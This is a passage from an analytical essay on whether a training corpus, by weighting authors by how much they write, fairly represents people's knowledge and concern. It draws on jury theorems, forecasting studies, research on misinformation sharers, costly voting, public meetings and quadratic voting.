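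Now suppose one of the five writes more than half of the text, and the model gives whichever answer most of the text supports, as it would at a temperature near zero. The model is then as accurate as that person, which means 90% for a strong judge and 60% for a weak one. Compared with a simple majority, the group gains 2.3 percentage points if the prolific member is a strong judge and loses 27.7 if not. To do better than a simple majority on average, the prolific member would have to be a strong judge more than 92% of the time. A member picked at random would be one 40% of the time, so it is not enough for prolific people to know a bit more than others on average.

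Some groups should follow one expert. Shapley and Grofman show that if three people are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time, they do best to let the 70% judge decide. But if the weakest improves from 55% to 65%, simple majority becomes the best rule. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* sets out when the best rule is a simple majority, a single expert or something in between. Shapley and Grofman add that in a large group a simple majority may be close to the best rule. This counts against volume weighting, because a training corpus has a vast number of authors.

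The strongest reply is that people in large crowds do not make independent errors. Lundberg (2017) points out that even an infinitely large group may fail when its members' judgements depend on one another, so expertise still matters. If thousands of residents took the same wrong traffic figure from one leaflet, the judgement of an engineer who checked it could deserve more weight than all of theirs. But this is a reason to give more weight to people who check. A word count does not identify those people, and Ana's sentences are not independent of each other either.

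Another problem is finding out how competent each person is. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) studies groups where the only evidence of competence is a record of right and wrong answers. When the records are long enough, using the observed success rates in the log-odds formula works nearly as well as knowing the true rates. For short records, the paper analyses a flatter rule, in which a person's weight is their observed success rate minus one half. Someone with a 99% record then gets about five times the weight of someone with a 60% record, instead of 11 times. This suggests weights should be more equal when there is less evidence about who the experts are. Nobody has marked Ana's million words right or wrong, so they are not a track record in this sense.

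### Are prolific people more accurate?

Forecasting is a good test because forecasts can be checked against what happened. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) used data from the Good Judgment Project, the research team that won a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Between 2011 and 2015, volunteers made more than 400,000 probability forecasts on almost 500 questions about world politics. They did not see each other's forecasts and could revise their own until the question closed.

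The study separated forecasts that changed from forecasts that were repeated. In one illustration, a forecaster gives a 25% chance that Bashar al-Assad will cease to be president of Syria by a certain date. She later enters 25% again, then 45%, and finally 9%. Of these four entries, the second only confirms her earlier forecast.

The most accurate forecasters revised often and in small steps. Frequent revisers also scored higher on tests of accumulated knowledge and open-mindedness, looked at more information and improved over time. This is good evidence for the expertise defence. However, less skilled forecasters tended to re-enter their old forecasts or make rare, large changes. Revising and repeating a forecast both add entries, so a simple count doesn't separate the entries that suggest skill from those that suggest a lack of it.

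Ana's million words are likewise a reason to trust her if they record twenty years of adjusting her view as new traffic surveys came out, but if they restate what she thought in the first year, they are, if anything, a reason to trust her less.

The tournament also differed from an internet forum. Participants had a bachelor's degree or were about to finish one, and the analysis included only people who had updated their forecasts on at least ten questions. A leaderboard listed the most accurate forecasters, and the scoring gave everyone a reason to revise only when they thought they could improve their accuracy. People who post about a bypass are seldom scored or ranked on whether they are right.

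The researchers also report an experiment in Scientific American. They randomly assigned about half of the forecasters to an hour of training, and this group went on to make smaller, more frequent updates and more accurate forecasts. The experiment shows that training changed both updating and accuracy, but not that revising more often would make an untrained person more accurate.

Past accuracy is a more direct guide to what people know than activity is. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) describes a growing body of research finding that people with a record of accurate forecasts tend to maintain it. Atanasov and colleagues cite earlier work in which weighting people by past performance made a group's forecasts more accurate, although another study found no benefit.

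Prediction markets, where people bet on events, automatically give more weight to traders with better records, because winning bets gives them more money to move prices with and losing bets leaves them with less. A training corpus has no equivalent mechanism, so someone who posts false claims every evening for fifteen years loses no influence by being wrong.

*Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg, 2024) matched US voter records to Twitter accounts and studied 664,391 registered voters who were active around the 2020 presidential election. Of these, 2,107 people, or 0.3%, posted 80% of the links to fake news. A link counted as fake news if it led to a site that passes for a news outlet but lacks the editorial standards that make news accurate. The researchers estimated that at most about 7% of these "supersharers" were bots, and most of the rest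 appear to have retweeted by hand, day after day.

More than 5% of the voters in the panel followed a supersharer, and supersharers' posts drew more replies, retweets and quotes than the comparison groups' posts, even after allowing for how many followers they had. So readers' attention can spread bad ideas as well as good ones.

The study selected supersharers for the amount of fake news they posted, so their results don't show that prolific people are generally less well informed. The 11,199 people in the same panel who posted 80% of the real political news were also prolific, sharing an average of 5.0 political links a day, more than ten times the panel's average. According to the study's supplementary materials, about one in 40 of their political links went to a fake news source, compared with about one in six for supersharers.

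Even so, the most active people were not the most reliable. Supersharers posted an average of 15.9 political links a day, three times as many as the heaviest sharers of real news, and were also over-represented among the most active members of that group. If influence were proportional to the number of political links posted, supersharers would have three times as much per person, on average, as those heavy sharers.

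But sharing a link is different from writing, and about three quarters of the average supersharer's tweets were retweets. The study shows that people who post a great deal can judge sources poorly, but it did not measure the accuracy of what they wrote themselves.

How much people write may be a better guide to how much they know when others check the text. Wikipedia editors can remove or rewrite one another's mistakes, so a person whose words survive for years has had their work checked to some extent. Question-and-answer sites often let readers vote answers up or down. A corpus mixes this kind of text with posts that nobody checked, and the mixture formula gives a word from either the same weight. Developers who give checked sources extra weight rely on the checking rather than on volume.

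### Can anyone be an expert on values?

Events can show whether a forecast was right, but they can't settle whether a quiet street is worth more than a busy shop. Nitzan and Paroush's result applies to people who have identical objectives and differ only in how well they can identify the best course of action. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983) say this line of research rests on the idea of a "true" ordering of the alternatives, judged by some standard such as the public interest, justice or efficiency. If Ana wants quiet and Ben wants passing trade for his shop, neither is mistaken, so neither has a probability of being right that could go into the formula. Ana may know more about roads than Ben does, but that does not make her wish for quiet count for more than his livelihood.

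Defenders can answer that some people do judge values better than others, perhaps because they have thought longer about hard cases or are less inclined to favour themselves. Mill believed this, and even held that moral worth matters more than intellect. But his *Thoughts on Parliamentary Reform* leaves moral worth out of the scale of votes because it is harder to test. The same difficulty makes it hard to tell whether people who write more are morally wiser. Someone may write a lot because of long reflection, which may also make them wiser, or because they hold a grudge.

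Where there may be no correct choice, Shapley and Grofman suggest treating the choice that an infinitely large population would make by majority vote as the correct one. A person's competence is then their chance of agreeing with that majority, so someone who understands their neighbours well deserves extra weight. This makes the formula usable for values, but it weakens much of the defence of volume, because the standard of correctness now comes from counting people equally. Prolific writers deserve more weight only if their views are unusually typical. In the three-writer example, Ana disagrees with the other two, which counts against giving her extra weight.

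The best reply is that many disagreements about values depend partly on facts. Residents who want quiet and residents who want trade might all change their minds if they learned that the bypass would cut the only bus route to the hospital. An engineer's forecast of how many lorries would leave the high street deserves more weight than a shopkeeper's guess. But when Ana writes that the bypass would be a "mistake", that word combines her forecast with her taste for quiet. The mixture formula weights both by how much she has written, although her expertise is relevant only to the forecast.

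## Does writing more show caring more?

Ana's million words might deserve weight even if she knows no more about roads than her neighbours do. People seldom spend years writing about something they don't care about, so the amount she has written may show how strongly she feels. A defender of volume weighting can therefore argue that prolific writers care more, without claiming that they have better judgement.

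*Intensity* is how strongly a person cares about the outcome of a decision, while *stakes* are how much the decision will affect them. Someone whose bedroom will be ten metres from a new road has high stakes, but she has no intensity until she hears about the plan. The argument from effort is about intensity, and it applies to stakes only if people care most about what affects them most.

Giving each person one vote ignores how strongly people feel. *A Theory of Intensity, Electoral Competition, and Costly Political Action* (Hill, 2022) addresses what the political scientist Robert Dahl called the "intensity problem" in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956). Dahl's crucial case was a minority that wants its alternative much more passionately than the majority wants the opposite. He blamed the American Civil War on intense preferences about the western lands.

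Kendall and Carey (1968), in *The "Intensity" Problem and Democratic Theory*, describe a milder case. Two couples have finished dinner and could play bridge, go to the cinema, listen to chamber music on the radio or just talk. Three of them don't much mind which they do, but Mr Smith minds enormously, because he is too tired for bridge or an outing and has had chamber music on all afternoon while he worked. Kendall and Carey write that some theorists think it obvious that Mr Smith should get his way, even if the other three all prefer the same alternative.

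Posner and Weyl (2015), in *Voting Squared*, put numbers on the problem. Suppose 10,000 people would each gain $100 from a new park, and 11,000 would each lose $2. The gains come to $1,000,000 and the losses to $22,000, so the park would leave the community $978,000 better off. The majority votes it down anyway. (Their remedy is quadratic voting.)

If these people wrote about the park instead, each in proportion to what they stood to gain or lose, about 98% of the text would favour it, although only 48% of the people do. A model trained on that text would reflect the community's gains and losses far better than a headcount would.

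But the example gives everyone's values in dollars, and in a real town nobody knows them. Mr Smith's friends can see that he is tired, but strangers have to rely on what people tell them. Hill notes, following Dahl, that people may not know how much they care or may have reasons to misreport it. If a council gave extra influence to residents who said they cared a lot, everyone would have a reason to say so.

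### How effort could reveal concern

People are less tempted to exaggerate how much they care when exaggerating takes time or effort. Chakravarty, Kaplan and Myles (2010) argue in *The Benefits of Costly Voting* that making voting burdensome can improve a decision by keeping people who care little at home, even if the burden itself benefits no one.

A simple version of their argument has two voters who want opposite things. Winning is worth 2 to a voter who cares a little and 10 to one who cares a lot, and each voter is equally likely to be either. If voting is free, both vote, they tie, and a coin decides. Now suppose voting costs 1.5. A vote raises the voter's chance of winning by 50 percentage points, which is worth 1 to a voter who cares a little and 5 to one who cares a lot, so only voters who care a lot turn out. When one of each kind meets, the one who cares a lot now always wins,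 which raises the total benefit from an average of 6 to 10. This happens half the time, so the average gain is 2. Each voter turns out half the time, so their combined cost averages 1.5, and together they are better off by 0.5.

This works only if the passionate voter cares much more than the lukewarm one. If winning were worth only 4 to the passionate voter, any burden heavy enough to keep the lukewarm voter at home would outweigh the whole gain.

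*Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare* (Krishna and Morgan, 2012) extends the idea to large elections. Suppose 90% of the public mildly prefers candidate A, while the other 10% prefers B more than nine times as strongly. Each person weighs the time and effort of voting against the benefit they would get if their candidate won, multiplied by the chance that a single vote decides the result. If that time and effort is uniformly distributed across people from zero upwards, a person's chance of voting is proportional to how much they care, so the smaller group casts more votes and B wins. Under these assumptions, majority rule picks the outcome with the greatest total benefit, as long as voting is voluntary.

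This is a serious argument for listening to whoever bothers to turn up. But in this model everyone who turns up still gets one vote, so intensity affects the result through how many people take part on each side. The same would happen if everyone who had written anything about the bypass counted equally. The argument from turnout therefore supports counting writers at least as well as it supports counting words.

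Hill's theory is closer to volume weighting, because people in it can choose how much effort to make. Candidates know which policy each voter prefers but not how much the voter cares. Before the election, voters can spend time or money on volunteering, donating, writing letters or going to meetings, and candidates infer from this how much they care. In one version of the model, two voters want one policy and a third wants the other. The third voter can win the candidates over only by giving up at least as much as someone who cared little would gain from the policy. Such a person would have no reason to give up that much, so the candidates can infer that the third voter cares intensely, and both may propose what the minority wants.

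The majority is worse off when this happens. In a version where anyone who cares intensely takes action, total welfare rises only if the intense voters care more than five times as much as the others. The figure is easiest to explain when fewer than half of voters are intense. For every time the minority gets its way, the two lukewarm majority voters lose 1 each and the three voters together spend an average of 3 on showing how they feel, so the minority voter must gain more than 5 for total welfare to rise. In *Frustrated Majorities* (2022), Hill argues that politicians who sometimes frustrate a majority in this way may be representing their constituents well.

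Large groups are a problem for the theory. If 10,000 people want a park, each can leave the letter-writing to the other 9,999. Hill keeps the result by assuming that candidates treat a group as intense only if every member acts, but no real group could get every member to act.

### When writing costs some people less

In the two-voter example, both people faced the same burden, but writing is much harder for some people than for others. The *burden of writing* is the time, effort, skill and access an author needs to produce a given amount of text. A simple model shows what happens when this burden varies.

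Suppose a person who writes *w* units of text gets a benefit of *uw*, where *u* is how much they care. Each unit is worth the same, which roughly fits the random ballot, where every extra word shifts the odds by a similar small amount. Suppose the writing costs *cw*²/2, so that each further unit is harder than the last, as it starts to eat into work or sleep. The next unit then costs *cw*. The person keeps writing until the next unit costs as much as it is worth, when *cw* = *u*, and so writes

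$$w=\frac{u}{c}$$

If *c* is the same for everyone, volume is a perfect measure of concern. Someone who cares twice as much writes twice as much.

In another version of the bypass story, Ana cares most but finds writing hard, because she works nights and is writing in her second language. Ben cares a fifth as much, but he types fast and has his afternoons free.

| | Concern (*u*) | Cost of writing (*c*) | Units written (*u*/*c*) | Total cost | Cost of the last unit |
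|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 10 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Ben | 2 | 0.1 | 20 | 20 | 2 |

Ben writes 95% of the text, although Ana has 83% of the concern. Even someone who could measure the total effort behind each person's writing would wrongly conclude that Ben cares more, because he spends four times as much effort as Ana. Her greater concern shows only in the last unit of text she writes, which takes her five times as much effort as Ben's last unit takes him.

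To work out how much a person cares from their writing, an observer has to multiply *w* by *c*. Hill's candidates can learn how strongly voters feel because they see how hard it is for each voter to act. A councillor who watches a nurse sit through a four-hour meeting after a night shift also has some idea of how hard it was for the nurse to be there. A training corpus records the words but very little about how hard they were for their writers to produce.

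Differences in volume are also too large for concern alone to explain. In the original example, Ana writes 10,000 times as much as Chloe. Posner and Weyl chose the numbers in their park example to show an extreme mismatch, and the park's supporters have 50 times as much at stake as its opponents. If Ana cares 50 times as much as Chloe, something else has to account for the remaining factor of 200.

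Taking logarithms of the formula gives log *w* = log *u* − log *c*. If concern and cost are unrelated, and cost varies twice as widely as concern on the log scale, differences in concern explain only a fifth of the variation in volume. Nobody has measured these two spreads for people who write online, so the share could be higher or lower.

A defender can accept that costs differ from person to person. Krishna and Morgan do, and assume only that costs are unrelated to preferences. The same reasoning applies to the volume of text. If both sides of the bypass question have the same mix of fast and slow typists, the differences cancel out in a large enough town, and each side's share of the text reflects its share of the concern. A model could then be right about the town even if it is badly wrong about Ana and Ben.

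The argument depends on whether people who find writing easy tend to want different things from people who find it hard. There is good reason to suspect that they do in Posner and Weyl's park example, because the park's supporters include families with young children, and parents of toddlers have few free evenings. If the opponents found writing 46 times as easy as the supporters did, they would write more than half of the text, even though the community would gain from building the park.

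The same caution applies to models of voting. *Costly Voting* (Börgers, 2004) is a standard reference for the idea that voluntary participation can be better than compulsory participation, but it doesn't show that participation reveals how strongly people care. Chakravarty and colleagues point out that everyone in Börgers's model who has a preference cares equally about it. *Is Mandatory Voting Better than Voluntary Voting?* (Krasa and Polborn, 2005) explains that each person in the model votes if their own cost of voting is below a certain cutoff. Voters in the model therefore differ from non-voters only in their cost of voting.

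Krasa and Polborn also describe a result by Colin Campbell for elections in which voting is harder for one side than for the other. In a large electorate, the candidate favored by most of the people who find it easiest to vote is almost certain to win, whatever share of the public prefers that candidate. Krishna and Morgan made their conclusion more guarded between drafts. In the published version (2015), they identify conditions on how voters' values, the difficulty of voting and the size of the electorate vary, and show that without these conditions a large election can choose the option with the smaller total benefit.

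Averaging over a large town is also less reliable when a few people write most of the text. One opponent of the park who wrote 10,000 times as much as a typical supporter would count as much as all 10,000 supporters. The defence relies on differences between writers cancelling out, which requires many people who write similar amounts, and the figures from Reddit and Naver suggest that most text does not come from such a group.

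### Who comes to the meeting?

Public meetings are a useful comparison because attending one takes an evening and can influence the decision. *Meetings with costly participation* (Osborne, Rosenthal and Turner, 2000) models meetings that reach a compromise among the people present. In the model, few people attend, and those who do have extreme positions. If the compromise is the median position of those present, the outcome is likely to be random.

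*Understanding Participatory Democracy*, Osborne's plain-language account of the work, explains the result with a meeting about school homework. Suppose you want no homework, and you expect the meeting to draw five other people who agree with you and five who want three hours a day. If you stay at home, the meeting will settle on the median, an hour and a half. If you go, your side has six of the eleven people and the median becomes no homework, which may be reason enough to give up your evening.

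A parent who wants an hour and twenty-five minutes would become the median by attending and move the result by five minutes, so she stays at home. Osborne, Rosenthal and Turner (2004) later corrected an error in one of the original paper's examples, but in the corrected version, people within a range of moderate positions still don't attend.

This gives a defender some support, since the people who attend are those who would lose most from the expected compromise. But a parent who stays away may care about homework just as much, and stay silent because she expects a result she can accept. Anyone who treated the attendees as a sample of all the parents would conclude that the school had two extreme camps and nobody in between. By the same reasoning, online text about a bypass would be missing the moderate view.

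Expecting to be outnumbered can also make one side speak up more than another when both care equally. In Krasa and Polborn's model, every voter gets the same benefit from winning, yet supporters of the less popular candidate are more likely to vote. As the electorate grows, their higher turnout comes to exactly offset their smaller number, so a candidate with 60% support has only an even chance of winning a very large election. A minority may therefore write a lot because it feels outnumbered, not because it cares more. But people in the model vote in order to swing a close result, so this effect probably matters less for writing on the web.

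Turner and Weninger (2004), in *Meetings with costly participation*, studied firms in the surf clam and ocean quahog fishery off the mid-Atlantic coast of the United States, where public meetings determine the regulations. Firms that preferred extreme policies were much more likely to attend than firms that preferred moderate ones. Larger firms, more influential firms and firms closer to the meeting also attended more. The first finding supports the idea that effort reflects what people want. The *u*/*c* formula would predict the distance finding from cost alone, since being closer to a meeting makes it easier to attend but doesn't make a firm care more about the regulations. The size finding could reflect either caring or cost, because a large firm has more money at stake and more staff to send.

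Welfare programmes are a better place to test this, because researchers can measure need separately from the effort people make to get help. Economists call a deliberately inconvenient requirement an ordeal. If people in greater need make more effort to get help, an ordeal should screen out those who need it least.

*Self-Targeting* (Alatas et al., 2016), a large field experiment in Indonesia, tested whether making households apply for cash transfers would direct the money to poorer ones. In some villages, households had to apply to take a test of their assets, while in others officials used the same test to enrol eligible households automatically. Recipients were substantially poorer where households had to apply. But the paper's estimates suggest that this was largely because better-off households expected to fail the test and did not bother applying. Making it a little harder to apply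 did not improve the targeting further.

So the application screened people mainly because it was backed by a test. Someone who writes a thousand posts about a bypass faces no such test, so a person who cares very little has no reason to think that anyone will find out and discard the posts.

Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, found that requiring effort can also screen out the wrong people. They studied closures of US Social Security Administration field offices, where staff help people apply for disability benefits. In the surrounding areas, applications fell by 10% and the number of recipients fell by 16%. Because recipients fell by more than applications, the people discouraged by the closures were more likely to have qualified than the average applicant. The effects were largest for people with moderately severe conditions and little education.

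These are decisions about whether to apply for money, which differs in many ways from posting online. Still, the disability study is about the closest field evidence to the case of Ana and Ben in the table. When a task became harder, people with real needs dropped out because they found it harder than others did.

### What does compulsive posting show?

The formula *w* = *u*/*c* assumes that people write in order to affect the outcome. That assumption is doubtful for voting and more so for writing. *On the Representativeness of Voter Turnout* (Kaplow and Kominers, 2020) cites an estimate that a vote in the 2008 US presidential election had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the result. Even a very strong preference, multiplied by so small a chance, gives almost no reason to take the trouble to vote. Yet millions of people vote, so they must get something from the act itself, such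 as a sense of duty or the pleasure of taking part.

Kaplow and Kominers argue that once many people vote for such reasons, their votes outweigh the effect that Krishna and Morgan describe. Who turns out then depends on how much trouble voting is for each person and how much they enjoy it. If both are unrelated to people's views, the voters have the same mix of views as the whole population, however few vote. But if both can vary with people's views in any way, "anything is possible". A population that leans heavily left could produce an electorate that leans just as heavily right.

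The point applies with even more force to a training corpus. Most of the people whose text is in it had no idea that they were influencing a language model, so a wish to do so cannot explain how much they wrote. They may have hoped to persuade other readers, or they may have liked writing, wanted company, or posted out of boredom. Adding the enjoyment of writing, *d*, to the benefit of each unit changes the formula to

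$$w=\frac{u+d}{c}$$

Suppose writing is now equally hard for Ana and Ben, with *c* = 1 for both. Ana has a concern of 10 and gets no pleasure from writing, so she writes 10 units. Ben has a concern of 2 but enjoys an argument, with *d* = 18, so he writes 20. Making writing equally hard for everyone is therefore not enough to make volume a measure of concern.

Defenders can reply that people enjoy writing about what they care about. Someone who dreads the bypass gets more relief from a furious post than someone who has barely thought about it. Kaplow and Kominers accept that turnout can reflect how strongly people feel if those with stronger preferences benefit more from voting, though this mechanism differs from the one in the earlier models. They add that other plausible assumptions give quite different results. So defenders have to show that enjoyment rises with concern about the issue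 and doesn't come mainly from attention, routine or a taste for conflict.

Research suggests that habit matters a good deal in what people share on social media. In *Sharing of Misinformation Is Habitual, Not Just Lazy or Biased*, Ceylan, Anderson and Wood (2023) studied how 2,476 participants shared news. They argue that likes and comments reward people for sharing until cues on the platform trigger it without much thought about the consequences. The 15% of participants with the strongest sharing habits accounted for 30% to 40% of the false news shared in the research.

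Habitual users in the same study also shared information that challenged their own political beliefs. Someone who shares both sides of an argument out of habit is not showing how much they want one side to win. But sharing takes a click and writing a paragraph takes thought, so habit probably explains less about long posts than about shared headlines.

In *Inside the Funhouse Mirror Factory*, Robertson, del Rosario and Van Bavel (2024) review evidence that a small, unrepresentative group produces much of what people see online. They cite a finding that 3% of active accounts are toxic and produce 33% of all content. They argue that seeing so much toxic content leads people to think extreme views are more common than they are.

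These posters may well care intensely. Someone who attacks strangers about a road every night for a year is not indifferent, even if the posting is compulsive. But they could care about the road, the attention, or beating the people on the other side, and only the first is a preference about the bypass. Even a sincere and passionate opponent might live 200 miles away, never use the road, and have almost nothing at stake.

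How someone's writing changes over time is better evidence of how much they care than how much they write. If Ana posts twice a year until the council moves the planned route to the end of her garden, then posts every day until it decides, and then stops, the timing suggests she cares about the route. If she posts forty times a day throughout, about whatever is in the news, she is posting out of habit. Naver's heaviest commenters keep commenting heavily from month to month, which could reflect either habit or lasting concern about politics, and we can't distinguish the two from monthly totals.

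Comparing how much one person writes on different subjects removes some of the distortion. If Ben types quickly on every subject, his speed raises his output on all of them. So if 60% of what he writes is about cycling and 1% is about the bypass, he probably cares much more about cycling, however much he writes in total. Hill likewise defines intensity as how much a voter cares about one policy relative to other political considerations. Weighting by volume does not make this comparison, so Ben's 1% can still outweigh everything a less talkative neighbour has written about the one thing she cares about.

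### Text that costs almost nothing

All the arguments from effort depend on somebody having put effort into the text. But a person with a language model can now turn a sentence of instructions into a thousand words in a few seconds. The student who sent millions of comments about net neutrality needed some skill with software, and those comments were crude by current standards.

Hiring gives the clearest evidence of what happens to a signal when writing takes less effort. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) measured how closely job applications were tailored to the job on Freelancer.com, a website where freelancers apply for short projects. Employers were willing to pay considerably more for workers who sent tailored applications before language models arrived, but not afterwards. Tailoring had been a useful signal because it took effort, and able workers were more willing to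 make that effort.

Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the market and used it to simulate hiring if written applications revealed nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often than in the market before language models, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. The study is about ability, not concern, but a reader of planning objections faces the same difficulty, because a detailed, well-organized letter no longer shows that someone spent an evening writing it.

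A large share of new text on the web may already be of this kind. Graphite, a marketing firm, ran software that detects machine-written text on 65,000 English-language articles from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. Graphite estimated in *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025) that language models were writing about half of newly published articles by late 2024, and that the share then levelled off. Such detectors make mistakes, and the sample leaves out comments and forum posts, so the estimate is rough and applies only to articles. It also doesn't show how much of this text developers keep when they filter their training data.

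Making writing easier could in principle make volume a better measure of concern. In the first version of the Ana and Ben example, Ana cares five times as much as Ben, but writing the same amount takes her 100 times as much effort. If a language model reduced her effort to Ben's level, she would write 100 units to his 20, and her share of the text would be 83%, the same as her share of the concern. People who write in a second language, or who have never written to a council before, may benefit most from such help.

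This works only if the effort of writing falls to the same level for everyone. If Ben automates his posts and Ana does not, and his effort per unit falls from 0.1 to 0.001, he writes 2,000 units to her one. The people most likely to automate first are those with the skill and motive, including companies and campaigns. The opponents of the Los Angeles pollution rules, for example, used an advocacy platform to send their comments.

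Even a burden that is equal for everyone doesn't distinguish people who care a lot from people who care a little once it is low enough. In the two-voter example, a burden of 1.5 kept the lukewarm voter at home. With any burden below 1, both vote and the outcome again depends on a coin flip. When posting an objection takes ten seconds, a resident's objection is very weak evidence that she cares strongly about the road.

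Machine-written text may not express its sender's preference at all. Suppose a resident with no firm opinion asks a model for a few paragraphs about the bypass for a neighbourhood newsletter and does not say which side to take. The model's default position comes from its training text, so the paragraphs will probably call the bypass a mistake. If the newsletter goes online and a developer later adds it to a training corpus, Ana's side gains a few hundred words from someone who did not care either way.

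## Does it work like cumulative or quadratic voting?

Some voting systems let people show how strongly they feel by putting more votes on the questions they care about most. If a training corpus works like one of these systems, Ana may write many words against the bypass for the same reason that a voter may put many votes on one question.

Suppose a council uses cumulative voting to ask 100 residents about the bypass, the library's opening hours and a new car park. Each resident has three votes and may put them all on one question. Sixty residents mildly favour the bypass and put one vote on each question. The other forty hate it and each put all three votes against it. The bypass loses by 120 votes to 60, and the forty have no votes left for the library or the car park.

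Storable votes work similarly across several referendums. In a simple version, each person has one ordinary vote on every question and one bonus vote to add to any question they choose.

In both systems, a second vote on the same question uses up one vote from the budget, just as the first does. Casella and Sanchez, in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, summarize the theoretical result that in a large electorate where people's preferences are independent, someone with several bonus votes does best to put them all on one question. The votes then show which question each person cares about most, but not how much more they care about it than the others. A resident who cares slightly more about the bypass than about the library votes the same way as one who cares only about the bypass. Posner and Weyl list cumulative voting among the remedies for majority tyranny that "badly misfire".

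Volume weighting resembles cumulative voting in that Ana's thousandth page counts as much as her first. But it doesn't give Ana and Chloe the same number of pages to use, the way cumulative voting gives each voter the same number of votes.

### Why the price has to be the square

Under quadratic voting, people buy votes, and *v* votes on one question cost *v*² dollars. One vote costs $1, two cost $4 and three cost $9. The side with more votes wins, and the money is returned to everyone in equal shares. In an example from Posner and Weyl, a town of 1,000 people collects $10,000 and returns $10 to each resident, so someone who spent $9 on three votes ends up $1 ahead.

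Without the square, every vote would cost the same amount, say *c* dollars. Suppose each vote is worth *u* dollars to the buyer, where *u* is what she would gain from winning multiplied by how much one more vote raises her chance of winning. If *u* is below *c*, she buys none. If *u* is above *c*, she buys all she can afford, or at least keeps buying until further votes hardly help.

Posner and Weyl illustrate this with two people, Pro and Con. Pro would gain $1,000 from a project and Con would lose $50. Votes cost $1 each, and each one shifts the odds by one percentage point. A vote is worth $10 to Pro, who buys many, and 50 cents to Con, who buys none. Thirty people like Con would lose $1,500 between them, more than Pro would gain, but none of them would buy a vote either, so the project would go ahead.

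Now charge *v*² for *v* votes. The buyer's net gain is *uv* − *v*². A little more of a vote costs her 2*v* per vote at the margin, so she stops when 2*v* = *u*, which gives

$$v=\frac{u}{2}$$

Someone who cares twice as much buys twice as many votes, which makes the number of votes a measure of concern. Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Quadratic Voting*, say that only a quadratic price has this property. Replacing the square with some other power *a* shows why. If *v* votes cost *v<sup>a</sup>*, the buyer stops at

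$$v=\left(\frac{u}{a}\right)^{1/(a-1)}$$

| Price of *v* votes | Votes bought by someone who cares ten times as much |
|---|---|
| *v*³ | 3.2 times as many |
| *v*² | 10 times as many |
| *v*<sup>1.5</sup> | 100 times as many |
| *v*<sup>1.25</sup> | 10,000 times as many |

As the power falls towards 1, which is the constant price, modest differences in concern turn into enormous differences in votes.

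In the park example, 10,000 people would each gain $100 and 11,000 would each lose $2. Suppose again that each vote shifts the odds by one percentage point. (The real figure would be far smaller, but that affects both sides equally.) A vote is then worth $1 to a supporter and 2 cents to an opponent. At the quadratic price, each supporter buys half a vote and each opponent buys a hundredth of one, since the theory allows fractions. The supporters have 5,000 votes in total and the opponents have 110, a split of 98 to 2, which is also the split between total gains and total losses.

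At any constant price between 2 cents and $1, the supporters buy all the votes they can afford and the opponents buy none. The park goes ahead, which is the better result. But it would also go ahead against 600,000 such opponents, whose losses of $1.2 million would exceed the supporters' gains. At the quadratic price, those opponents would have 6,000 votes and win. At a constant price below 2 cents, everyone buys all the votes they can afford. With equal budgets, the original 11,000 opponents then outvote the 10,000 supporters, as they would in an ordinary referendum.

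The earlier formula *w* = *u*/*c*, in which people write in proportion to their concern, assumes that writing *w* units takes effort of *cw*²/2. Effort then rises with the square of the amount written, as the price of votes does in quadratic voting. If effort rises in some other way, the formula no longer holds.

Using effort instead of money doesn't by itself make volume weighting different from quadratic voting. Glen Weyl, who proposed quadratic voting, would rather give each voter an equal allowance of credits, perhaps 100 a year, than let people pay in dollars. The Big Questions' *Quadratic Voting* (2018) argues that the currency doesn't matter as long as the price is quadratic. A defender of volume weighting can therefore propose hours as the currency.

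### How the real systems perform

Casella and Sanchez tried storable and quadratic votes on four proposals that campaigners were preparing for California's ballot in November 2016. The proposals concerned bilingual classes, immigration checks by police, teachers' job security, and public votes on infrastructure projects costing more than $2 billion. The researchers recruited 647 Californians online, asked how they would vote, and had them divide 100 points among the proposals by importance.

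About half of the participants then received one bonus vote on top of their ordinary votes. The others used a simplified quadratic system, in which they could cast four votes worth 1 each, three worth 1.2 each, two worth 1.5 each, or one worth 2. Somebody who put everything on one proposal therefore gave up half their total voting weight.

Both systems produced the same four outcomes as majority voting. A single election is weak evidence about a voting system, so Casella and Sanchez drew 10,000 simulated electorates from each group's answers and tried several assumptions about how people use their votes. On average, the less popular side won at least one of the four questions in 35% of the simulations with bonus votes and 30% of those with quadratic votes.

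They scored the results on a scale where 0% is what tossing a coin would achieve and 100% means the side with more points always wins. Bonus votes scored 85%, against 71% for majority voting among the same people. Quadratic votes scored 98%, against 94% for majority voting in that group. Both systems did better than majority voting under every assumption, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

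Some of the minority victories also lowered total welfare. In simulations using participants' actual choices, this happened in 28% of minority victories with bonus votes and 36% of those with quadratic votes. One problem was that people concentrated their votes too much. In the quadratic group, 40% chose the single heavy vote, although only 24% should have, according to their own points.

In *Who cares?*, Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024) used a survey experiment to test whether quadratic voting is a better measure of how much people care about an issue than simply asking them. They randomly assigned 3,551 Americans to one of three ways of giving their opinions on ten issues. The first group rated how strongly they favoured or opposed each policy. The second also rated how important each issue was to them personally. The third had 100 credits to spend on votes at a quadratic price.

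All of them could then act on their opinions by giving part of a possible $100 lottery prize to a group campaigning for or against gun control or immigration, or they could keep it all. Four months later, 1,569 of them had the chance to write to their senators about real bills on abortion and the minimum wage.

The quadratic votes predicted donations significantly better than the simple ratings did. In the later tasks, they were at least twice as strongly related to behaviour as the simple ratings were. But that sample was smaller, and the experiment could not show that quadratic votes predicted behaviour better than ratings combined with an importance question. The votes also reflected how much people had at stake. On the rating scale, nearly everyone strongly supported equal pay for women and men. Among respondents who had credits to spend, groups that bought more votes for equal pay had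 a higher share of women.

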